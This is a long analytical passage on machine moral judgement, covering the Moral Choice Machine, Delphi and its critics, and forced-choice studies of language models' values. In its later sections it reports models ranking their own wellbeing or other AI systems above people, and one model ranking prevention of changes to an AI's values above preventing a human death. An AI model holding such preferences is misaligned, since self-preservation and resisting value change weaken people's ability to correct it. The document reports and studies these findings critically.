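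Singer's position also depends on an intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this intuition rational and doubts that evolution produced it, because evolution gave people little concern for strangers in general. But he admits that it isn't easy to say what would make a moral judgement rational. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* draws a milder conclusion from the neuroscience. It gives intuitions a modest role and keeps reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

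These arguments affect two common intuitions about meat differently. The belief that eating meat is harmless is exposed to every bias on Huemer's list. The belief that killing a person is far worse than eating one meal of meat is less exposed, because people who have given up meat share it, it doesn't require anyone to imagine billions of animals, and we can say what the murder victim loses. A bias towards our own species could still play a part, since everyone who makes this judgement is human, but the calculation gave the animals' suffering equal weight and still produced the same ranking.

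### Four signs of error

We can find some defects in a ranking without a moral theory or an opinion about meat. For example, we can compare the Moral Choice Machine with an imagined language model that also ranks eating meat as worse than killing a person, but defends the ranking. When a user asks why, the model answers that "eating meat" refers to a lifetime of eating factory-farmed meat, that an animal's suffering has the same weight as a person's, and that the comparison is between 225 years of suffering and 40 years of lost life.

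**Instability under paraphrase.** Two descriptions of the same act should get the same rank. If "eat meat" ranks below "kill people" but "have meat for dinner" ranks above "take human lives", at least one ranking is wrong. The closest published test of the Moral Choice Machine added "good" to "harm people", which raised the score by more than ten times the gap between eating meat and killing people. The imagined model passes if its ranking stays the same when a user rewords the question. Its answer should change when the user asks about a single meal, because that is a different act.

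**Conflict with other verdicts.** If a model's verdicts conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, then avoiding it should score well. The Moral Choice Machine's low scores for vegetarianism and bread don't fit that explanation, or any other obvious one. To be consistent, the imagined model would have to rate eggs and milk from factory farms as wrong too, which Huemer's student also condemns, and lentils as acceptable. Consistency doesn't prove that verdicts are true, since a person who approved of both factory farming and Fred's basement would be consistent.

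**Lack of reasons.** The Moral Choice Machine outputs only a number, so there is no premise to check. On its own, this is the weakest of the four signs, because reasons have to stop somewhere. Singer offers no deeper reason why five deaths are worse than one, and most people would struggle to say why pain is bad. But a surprising claim needs more support than an obvious one. The thickness of the folded paper is believable only because anyone can repeat the multiplication. Critics can check the imagined model's claim in a similar way, by looking up the number of animals and disputing the moral weight.

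A ranking can have a cause unrelated to morality. The order of meat and killing reversed when the researchers changed the readout, so it depended on their method rather than on the two acts. The ranking is therefore not evidence about meat, though it could still be correct.

The imagined model needs a harder test, because the reasons it gives might have nothing to do with its verdict, as with Haidt's participants. A tester could change the facts and see whether the verdict changes too. If the meal is mussels, or the animals lived well and died painlessly, the argument from suffering loses most or all of its force, so the severity rating should fall. If the rating stayed the same, the argument would have played no part in the model's ranking.

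This last sign depends partly on theory, since the tester has to decide which causes are morally irrelevant. Everyone can agree that the wording of a yes or no answer is irrelevant, but physical closeness to the victim is more controversial, and Singer is making a moral judgement when he dismisses it.

An imagined model that passed all these tests could still be wrong, but its critics would have to find a false premise, not just call the ranking absurd. The most obvious candidate is the equal weight it gives to animal and human suffering. If animal suffering should count for less than about 18% as much as human suffering, a lifetime of eating meat is not as bad as one killing, on the assumptions used here.

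## Training a model on people's moral judgements

In their 2020 article, Schramowski and colleagues proposed to repair the Moral Choice Machine's rankings by training it further on actions with labelled moral scores. They compared this to debiasing, the removal of stereotypes from word embeddings. They hoped researchers could delete the link between "nurse" and "female" and still keep the judgement that one should not kill people. They didn't test the repair in the article, but a year later researchers in Seattle trained a language model, Delphi, directly on 1.7 million moral judgements. Delphi's verdicts are far more sensible than the Moral Choice Machine's, but very few of the judgements in its training data compare one act with another.

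### Removing a stereotype from embeddings

Debiasing comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word embeddings. Words such as "she" and "he" differ mainly in gender, so the arrows from one to the other in many such pairs point roughly the same way. Call an arrow of length 1 in that direction g. For each word w that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", the procedure subtracts the part of its embedding that lies along g:

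new embedding = w − (w · g) g

The new embedding is at right angles to g, so the word no longer leans towards either end. A second step makes the two words in a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", equally distant from every neutral word.

To test the result, ten crowdworkers judged whether the embeddings' analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" reflected stereotypes. Before debiasing, at least eight workers saw a stereotype in each of 15 or more analogies, including "registered nurse" with "physician" and "sewing" with "carpentry". After debiasing, at least eight saw one only in "hostess" with "bartender".

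An invented example shows what the procedure leaves behind. The first number in each embedding is the word's position along the gender direction, and positive means female:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 3) |
| receptionist | (2, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |
| plumber | (−2, −4, 3) | (0, −4, 3) |
| engineer | (−2, −3, 4) | (0, −3, 4) |

All four words now have a gender score of zero. But "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "receptionist", 0 to "engineer" and −0.28 to "plumber", so a program could still sort the jobs into the original two groups from their neighbours. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that, in real embeddings, the distances between supposedly neutral words still revealed gender stereotypes after two different debiasing methods, and concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

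A repaired Moral Choice Machine could have the same problem. Engineers might move "eat meat" along the direction from "no" to "yes" until its score looked right. The phrase would keep its other neighbours, and similar unlabelled phrases might keep their old scores, so a different readout could bring back the old ranking.

Debiasing also has an easier target. If "nurse" should be neutral, its gender score should be zero. "Eat meat" has no such obvious moral score, so someone has to choose one, and people who disagree about eating meat will choose different scores.

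### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi on moral judgements from crowdworkers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the final account of the project, traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 imagined presenting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. The paper gives two reasons for preferring examples to rules. Machines struggle to apply abstract rules that conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Learning from many people's judgements also leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

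The training collection, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines five existing datasets. The counts come from *Can Machines Learn Morality?*:

| Dataset | What people judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry, reworked | Statements of social rules, half of them reversed | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | Right and wrong ways to pursue a goal in a short story | 144,000 |
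| Scruples | Pairs of actions from Reddit anecdotes | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts that may be offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday actions | 20,948 |

The Norm Bank's total of 1.7 million examples overstates the number of separate judgements. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues turned these into training examples by rephrasing actions as questions, adding context and reversing judgements. The resulting examples make up about 87% of the Norm Bank, or roughly five for each rule of thumb.

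ETHICS is the dataset closest to the labelled moral scores that the Darmstadt group had in mind. It has sections on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. From ETHICS, Delphi's training used only short scenarios in the common-sense morality section, each labelled wrong or not wrong. The dataset excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design, so a model can learn from it that stealing is wrong but not how to handle cases on which people disagree.

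Jiang and colleagues started with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used a version that already had extra training on common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on facts. For example, knowing why it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. Training on the Norm Bank then took about 72 hours.

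The finished model has three modes:

- In free-form mode, the user describes a situation. Delphi classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short comment such as "It's rude".
- In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees.
- In comparison mode, the user enters two actions, and Delphi picks the more acceptable one.

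Only the comparison mode ranks actions directly. It accounts for less than 2% of the training examples, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* covers it only in an appendix because comparing actions "is not the intended use of Delphi".

### How well Delphi predicts people's judgements

Delphi's answers matched people's judgements on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples held out from its training. Jiang and colleagues compare this with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and 79.5% for GPT-4, both without examples in the prompt. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8%.

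Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two human evaluations, in which crowdworkers judged whether its written answers were plausible, whereas GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of two automatic scores. Delphi averages about 96% on those automatic scores, so its lead over GPT-3 given no examples is larger than the published comparison suggests. But the automatic scores count "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer. When the three classes are scored separately, Delphi's accuracy falls to 80.4%.

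Some of the lead probably comes from knowing the annotators' conventions, such as which acts count as discretionary. A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% after training on about 1,400 examples, a thousandth of the data.

A better test of generalization used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by changing the context of simple actions. Delphi got 88.7% right and GPT-3 at most 75.4%. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated mowing the lawn late at night negatively, unless one lives in the middle of nowhere. Unlike Delphi, GPT-3 rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child as acceptable.

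This is a large improvement on the Moral Choice Machine. Delphi learned from the labels that ordinary acts are acceptable and that context can excuse a harmful one. It also rated as acceptable almost all the actions towards animals that one researcher had classed as speciesist, so its judgements about meat are close to common opinion. If the meat ranking was wrong to condemn an ordinary meal, training on the labels corrected the error. However, someone who agrees with Peter Singer would say that the model only learned a common prejudice.

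### Delphi's odd verdicts

When Delphi went online in October 2021, visitors to its website quickly found verdicts that hardly anyone would accept. The blog AI Weirdness collected several. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan discussed others in an article for the Carnegie Council, as did Jim Davies in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). Delphi's makers reported some themselves. The table groups them by what seems to have gone wrong:

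| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| A poor excuse reverses the verdict | Stealing a giraffe from the zoo is wrong, but okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe". Turning the planet into paperclips is bad, but okay "if the humans technically asked me to". Performing genocide is okay if it creates jobs. |
| Numbers have arbitrary limits | Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children is okay, but $15 billion is wasteful. Practising drums is okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. |
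| One word outweighs the rest | Violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children is immoral. Looking at three plush giraffes without apologizing is rude. |
| Rewording changes the verdict | Torturing a cat in secret is cruel, but doing it if others don't see is okay. |
| The verdict depends on who is involved | A man not cooking dinner is okay, but a woman not cooking dinner is not. Telling a Christian that God does not exist is okay, but telling a Muslim is wrong. |
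| Taste or health passes for morality | Getting a fecal transplant, a medical treatment, is disgusting. |

The giraffe verdict resembles the Moral Choice Machine's errors caused by compliments, since "awesome" makes the giraffe more attractive without making the theft any better. The paperclip case, which alludes to a thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal, differs slightly. A request often makes an everyday act acceptable, such as borrowing a car or cutting someone's hair. Delphi may have learned this pattern without learning that a request doesn't justify destroying the planet.

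For the plush giraffes, AI Weirdness suggests that mentioning a missing apology implies that someone expected one. The same rule underlies reporting bias. Delphi seems to have learned this rule from its examples and applied it where no apology was due.

Delphi's verdicts on the Christmas presents are less absurd than they look, because anyone who thinks that some amount is wasteful has to draw a line somewhere, and $15 billion is a reasonable thing to object to. But it is odd that the line lies above $15 million, which Allen and Karlan take as a sign that Delphi's opinions favour the rich. The drumming verdict can't be defended in the same way, because nothing relevant changes in those fifteen minutes.

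People found many of these examples by trying to make Delphi fail, so the examples don't show how often it fails. A more systematic test by Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and with about 6% of those about groups such as the poor or the homeless. When the statements used "should have the right" instead of "have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore be descriptions of how the world treats poor people rather than moral judgements.

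An updated version of Delphi no longer gave a negative verdict on the potatoes, according to the Carnegie Council article. New labels can correct a bad verdict once someone has found it, but they don't remove the underlying weakness. After training on 1.7 million labels, Delphi was still sensitive to wording and to pleasant associations, the Moral Choice Machine's main faults, although these now affect fewer verdicts.

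### The principles behind its answers

If Delphi can judge new situations, it must have learned something more general than its examples. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to identify what it had learned by giving it psychological questionnaires. They turned each item into several differently worded prompts to reduce the effect of phrasing.

One questionnaire measures how much people base their morality on personal freedom, community and religion. Delphi's answers gave the most weight to freedom and the least to community. On a second, they gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, purity and loyalty. A third measures agreement with two parts of utilitarianism. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none of the statements that one may harm some people for a greater good.

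This profile resembles that of young, educated, liberal Americans, the group that probably supplied most of the labels. But some of the evidence is weak. Half of the second questionnaire asks for agreement with concrete statements, and in early trials Delphi agreed with all of them, whichever moral concern they tested. The researchers could tell the concerns apart in that half only by using milder opposites of the statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". The scores may therefore partly reflect how Delphi handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

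The principles also predicted Delphi's verdicts on particular cases poorly. Fraser and colleagues expected Delphi to reject sacrificing one person to save several. It rejected this in eight such stories and in the case of the large man on the footbridge, but it approved of switching the trolley to another track. Most people agree with Delphi on both trolley cases, so it may have learned the popular verdicts without a principle that connects them.

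They also expected Delphi to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, since people who base morality on personal freedom usually do. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. Delphi condemned this and the acts in the four other stories like it.

Researchers had earlier asked 330 people to rate how wrong 16 breaches of convention were, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. The average rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 "wrong", the same label it gives to killing a bear.

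Majority labels can also hide disagreement. An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. The second answer is closer to the majority view, but a user can't learn from either answer that a large minority disagrees with that view.

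### Adding rules to learned judgements

Rawls later changed his method, arguing in 1971 for reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements correct each other. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* left the use of top-down principles largely to future work, but the 2025 paper describes two systems that the researchers built and tested.

The simpler one, Delphi+, received extra training on 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about gender, race or religion. The researchers chose only the topics. The judgements still came from crowdworkers, who corrected the answers they thought were wrong. On the human rights test, the error fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% for the statements with "should".

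The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules. They come from Bernard Gert's list of ten moral rules, which includes rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. Given an act such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", the system works in four steps:

1. It rewords the act and splits it into parts, such as "performing genocide" and "creating jobs".
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the act, the rewordings and the parts, along with the verdicts of the rules.
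3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that conflict.
4. It decides which verdicts to drop, then takes a majority vote among the rest.

For the last step, the program looks for the selection with the highest total:

total = weights of the verdicts it keeps + number of conflicts it resolves by dropping a verdict

Delphi's verdicts on the whole act and its rewordings have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. Suppose the system collects these verdicts, which are invented:

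| Source of the verdict | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, whole act | okay | 3 |
| Delphi, reworded act | wrong | 3 |
| Delphi, "performing genocide" | wrong | 1 |
| Delphi, "creating jobs" | good | 1 |
| Rule against killing | wrong | 1 |
| Rule against causing pain | wrong | 1 |

The "okay" conflicts with each of the four "wrong" verdicts. Keeping everything gives a total of 10. Dropping the "okay" loses 3 points but resolves four conflicts, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. Dropping the four "wrong" verdicts gives only 4 + 4 = 8. The program therefore drops the "okay", which leaves a four-to-one majority for "wrong".

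With these weights, however, "okay" verdicts from Delphi can still outweigh the rules. If Delphi had also judged the reworded act okay, each of the two "okay" verdicts would conflict with each of the three "wrong" ones, making six conflicts. Dropping the three "wrong" verdicts would give 7 + 6 = 13, while dropping the two "okay" verdicts would give 4 + 6 = 10. The verdict on genocide that creates jobs would therefore be "okay" again, despite two rules against it.

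Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage may be that a person can see which verdicts conflicted and which one the program dropped. Jiang and colleagues stress that they don't endorse Gert's rules and that engineers could use others. The system never revises the rules in light of the cases, so it covers only part of what Rawls proposed.

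### Objections and replies

Some critics think no amount of extra training could make such a system acceptable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call models of this type "unsafe at any accuracy" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, which expands their earlier critique of Delphi. Delphi's makers have answered most of their objections, with varying success.

**Many of the labels aren't moral.** Delphi labels drinking soy milk as bad if one is allergic to soy, which is unwise but not unethical. Talat and colleagues also point out that the answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether "should" refers to one's wishes, one's goals or the rules. Jiang and colleagues reply that they include both moral and conventional norms because moral psychologists have found no coherent boundary between them. That may justify collecting the labels together. But even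 if the boundary is vague, killing is clearly a moral matter and using ketchup isn't, and a model that uses "wrong" for both loses a distinction that people make.

**Short descriptions leave out context.** People respond differently to a moral dilemma in virtual reality than on paper, and it's hard to know in advance which details matter. The 259 rewritten situations partly address this problem by showing that Delphi uses context when a user supplies it. But Delphi still gives a verdict when that context is missing, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists longer and more complex situations as an open problem.

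A system that issues moral judgements is prescribing how people should act. Delphi's makers compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that treating popular opinion as binding would need a further argument, which they don't offer. But the survey reports percentages for a named population, and Delphi's answers include neither.

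Talat and colleagues say it is a category error to treat morality like guessing the weight of an ox, where the average of a crowd's guesses can be very accurate. Much of Europe is prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on European opinion could learn that prejudice. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* instead compares moral judgement to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, and suggests that if there are moral truths, averaging many judgements might approach them.

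The comparison with marbles works only if people's errors are independent. Suppose that each judgement is the truth plus a bias that everyone shares plus an individual error. With enough people the individual errors cancel out, and the average approaches

truth + shared bias

Adding annotators from the same population makes the average judgement more precise but no less prejudiced. Delphi's developers added principles because they accept that crowdworkers share prejudices.

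*Can Machines Learn Morality?* responds to the objection that conflicting judgements cannot produce a consistent ethics. It points out that scientists start from conflicting measurements and moral philosophers from conflicting intuitions, yet both can reach consistent theories. This is a convincing answer to the general objection, but the paper concedes that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way scientific and philosophical methods require. The drumming and tortured cat examples show that Delphi's output can be inconsistent too.

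**Nobody is accountable.** A crowdworker can defend a judgement or change it after an argument. Delphi combines thousands of such judgements into verdicts that no single person holds, so the people it judges have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues think this matters because societies have improved their morals through dissent, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. They would prefer AI systems to be safe in the way seat belts are, without any moral reasoning. Delphi's makers agree that people should decide when to use such a system and that nobody should treat it as an authority. But they add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and that regulation and human supervision cannot catch every problem.

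The original 2021 Delphi paper called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to complex situations. Allen and Karlan also accused it of ignoring two decades of work on combining top-down and bottom-up methods. The 2025 paper, which added the philosopher Regina Rini as a co-author, cites this work and tests a combination of the two methods.

### Why labels for single acts don't fix a ranking

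Neither side of this debate says much about severity, which is what the meat ranking gets wrong on most readings. The reason Delphi's labels don't settle it is mathematical. Suppose that a model gives each act a hidden score from 0 to 100 and calls it wrong if the score is above 5. These two invented models give completely different scores:

| Action | Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
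| Killing a person | wrong | 99 | 12 |
| Stealing a bicycle | wrong | 45 | 30 |
| Being rude to a waiter | wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Greeting a friend | not wrong | 0 | 0 |

Both models match every label, so both are 100% accurate, but Model B treats rudeness as far worse than killing. The labels only determine which side of the line each act falls on, so three wrong acts can be ranked in any of six orders without affecting accuracy, and ten can be ranked in any of 3,628,800. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't rank wrong acts against each other either.

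Delphi's written comments contain a little more information, since "cruel" sounds worse than "rude". But for the ETHICS and Social Bias Frames examples, the researchers took the comments from a ready-made list that matched the label, so the choice between "bad" and "wrong" in those comments doesn't indicate severity.

Delphi's confidence doesn't measure how wrong an act is either. It measures the certainty of a classification, which can be almost total for both a murder and a rude remark. In an experiment on writing stories, Delphi's makers ranked possible sentences by a score of this kind, the probability of "good" minus the probability of "bad", and picked one at random when several scored above 0.999.

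Labels that compare two acts would solve the problem in the table. Two are enough:

- Killing a person is worse than stealing a bicycle.
- Stealing a bicycle is worse than being rude to a waiter.

Only one of the six orders fits both labels. Model A satisfies them and Model B fails both.

Comparisons can also say something about the size of a gap if people disagree. A common statistical model assumes that the probability of someone judging act a to be worse than act b depends on the difference between their severity scores:

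P(a is worse than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sₐ − s_b))

If 75% of people think stealing a bicycle is worse than rudeness, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. If 90% think so, it is 2.2. But if everyone agrees that killing is worse than stealing, the formula puts no upper limit on the gap. This again confuses agreement with severity, because a unanimous vote would look the same if killing were only slightly worse. To measure how much worse killing is, researchers would have to ask people to rate each act on a scale, or to say how many thefts would be as bad as one killing.

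Comparing two acts doesn't settle whether either is wrong. Fraser and colleagues note that Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. People could agree with that ranking whether they think the first act is right or both are wrong. A model of severity therefore needs judgements of single acts as well as comparisons between acts.

Delphi learned from 23,596 comparisons, but they come from Reddit anecdotes, and the published examples are mild. One pairs going to bed earlier than a roommate with being dishonest to one's parents about university. Delphi chose the answer people preferred in 77.8% of the test pairs. Always giving the more common answer would score about 52%. Delphi did much better on single acts. Talat and colleagues reproduce a stranger example, in which Delphi judged stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" to be more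 acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". They note that the first phrase is ambiguous, since the cheeseburger could be the weapon or belong to the victim.

Developers of later language models also train them on comparisons, but usually of two answers to a user rather than two acts. To correct the meat ranking directly, people would have to compare acts as different as eating a meal and killing a person, and the Darmstadt group called such comparisons questionable.

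## Moral rankings drawn from current language models

Researchers can now ask a language model to make thousands of comparisons between very different acts and outcomes, and to give its reasons. A model that gives reasons can still produce an implausible ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Such rankings mostly compare lives saved, so they give only indirect evidence of how current models would rank eating meat against killing people.

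### Recovering a ranking from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks "A" chooses each outcome half the time and appears indifferent between them.

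Models don't always make the same choice twice, so the researchers represented the value of an outcome x as a bell curve with a mean μx, called its utility, and a spread σx. In this Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Outcome | μ | σ |
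|---|---|---|
| Saving a person | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Saving a dog | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Receiving a kayak | −0.5 | 0.6 |

For the person and the dog, the difference in means is 1.0 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model chooses saving the person over saving the dog with probability Φ(1) = 84%. It chooses saving the dog over receiving the kayak with probability Φ(1.5) = 93%, and saving the person over receiving the kayak with probability Φ(2.95) = 99.8%. In practice, a program starts from the choices and searches for the values of μ and σ that fit them best.

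The fit was good for large models. When the researchers sampled three outcomes at a time, the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

However, utilities measure how consistently a model chooses, not how much is at stake. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a gap between two utilities is meaningful only relative to the inconsistency of the choices. A model that reliably saves eleven people rather than ten will show a wide gap between outcomes that differ by one life. Treating that gap as a measure of severity would be the same mistake as treating agreement as one.

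### Exchange rates between lives

An exchange rate comes closer to severity, because it says how many units of one outcome a model treats as equal to one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose, with invented values, that the utility curve for saving N people is ln N + 2.3 in country J and ln N in country K. Since ln 1 = 0, saving one person in J has a utility of 2.3. Saving M people in K has the same utility when ln M = 2.3, so M = e^2.3, or about 10.

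Because the rate grows exponentially with the gap between the utilities, small errors in the utilities become large errors in the rate. A gap of 2.0 instead of 2.3 would give a rate of 7.4, and a gap of 2.6 would give 13.5. The slope matters even more. If both curves rose half as steeply, a gap of 2.3 would give a rate of about 100.

GPT-4o traded ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. They see its pattern of choices as evidence of values that are hidden in its explicit answers.

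### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the hierarchy of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

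When the only options are "A" and "B", a model has to pick one even if it has no preference. If some slight association tips the choice the same way each time, the utilities will show a clear gap even though the association is only breaking a tie. But a tie-breaker should matter only when the numbers of lives are equal, so a model that valued all lives equally would save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their result casts more doubt on the hierarchy than on the ten-to-one rate. Researchers could test the rate by offering a neutral option in choices between one life and ten.

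In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, but chose an option when the researchers told them to. The forced choice may not be the sincere answer, even if "no preference" is just the polite answer that developers have trained models to give. Both the refusal and the choice are responses to a prompt, and neither is obviously closer to what the model would do if it had to allocate medicine.

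### Wording, order and task

Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities under changes in language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and reported high correlations throughout. Other researchers found moral answers much less stable. Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgements, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those judgements cannot be upheld. Khan and colleagues found that superficial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate test on job applications, asking models to explain themselves before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

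Both sides could be right, because a correlation across very different outcomes can hide instability among similar ones. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made the same choices as part of different tasks: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or no particular task. They could reason at some length before choosing. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. Within each type of outcome, they agreed less:

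| Type of outcome | Average correlation between tasks | Lowest correlation between two tasks, averaged over models | Significant changes in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 0.92 | 0.83 | 34% |
| Human lives in different regions | 0.88 | 0.71 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 20% |
| Power for AI systems | 0.96 | 0.92 | 19% |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 7% |

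The hundred-verb test of the Moral Choice Machine had the same weakness. Any sensible method will rank a nuclear war below a gift of money, and easy comparisons like this keep the overall correlation high. The contested rankings are among the least stable. In a school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings.

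Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate between two outcomes typically varied by a factor of 2.47 across tasks. Their rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated a number of lives. The ratio is unstable when the lower utility is close to zero, because a shift from 0.1 to 0.3 changes it by a factor of three. When the researchers used a large sum of money as the fixed point of comparison, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

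Ordinary rewording had a weaker effect than changing the task. In a related experiment on opinions about countries, one model's answers differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between tasks, but in only 10% of those between paraphrases. Across all the models in that experiment, about a fifth of decisions were inconsistent when the options swapped places. Presenting both orders stops the order from favouring either option, but it doesn't make individual decisions more reliable.

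### People, animals and AI systems in newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found was not peculiar to older models. One set of outcomes compared saving people with saving animals and AI systems. The table shows the highest and lowest ranked outcomes for five of the models:

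| Model | Three highest | Three lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60 humans, 60 giant pandas, 60 African elephants | 1 king cobra, 1 Komodo dragon, 1 cockroach |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60 humans, 2 humans, 60 African elephants | 1 tarantula, 1 cockroach, 1 jellyfish |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 humans, 60 rhinoceroses, 60 orcas | 1 AI, 1 cockroach, 2 tarantulas |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 60 humans, 2 humans, 1 human | 1 cockroach, 1 AI, 1 jellyfish |
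| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60 humans, 2 humans, 1 human | 1 cockroach, 2 cockroaches, 60 cockroaches |

All seven models ranked saving 60 humans highest. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving one person above saving 60 of any other animal on the list. GPT-5.4 mini apparently ranked saving 60 pandas above saving two people. Many people would reject that ranking, but a conservationist might defend it because pandas are rare.

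These results are far closer to common opinion than the Moral Choice Machine's, but they don't show how the models would rate eating meat. The animals near the top are popular wild species, and no farmed animal is among any model's three highest or lowest. A model could give a pig's life a very low value and still rate the way farms treat pigs as wrong, or give it a high value and rate eating bacon as acceptable. Researchers would have to ask about eating and killing directly.

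The newer rankings also undermine two of the claims about GPT-4o. GLM-5.1 ranked saving an AI level with saving a cockroach, and so did MiMo V2.5 Pro, so putting AI systems above people is not a general tendency of language models. GLM-5.1 also had almost no preference between religions. Its utility for saving one person was −2.26 for a Christian, −2.19 for an atheist and −2.18 for a Buddhist, while its utility for saving 1,000 Buddhists was +2.06. If its utilities follow the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues used, and the slope is the same for every religion, then

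slope = (2.06 + 2.18) / ln 1,000 = 0.61

Christians per atheist = e^((2.26 − 2.19) / 0.61) = 1.12

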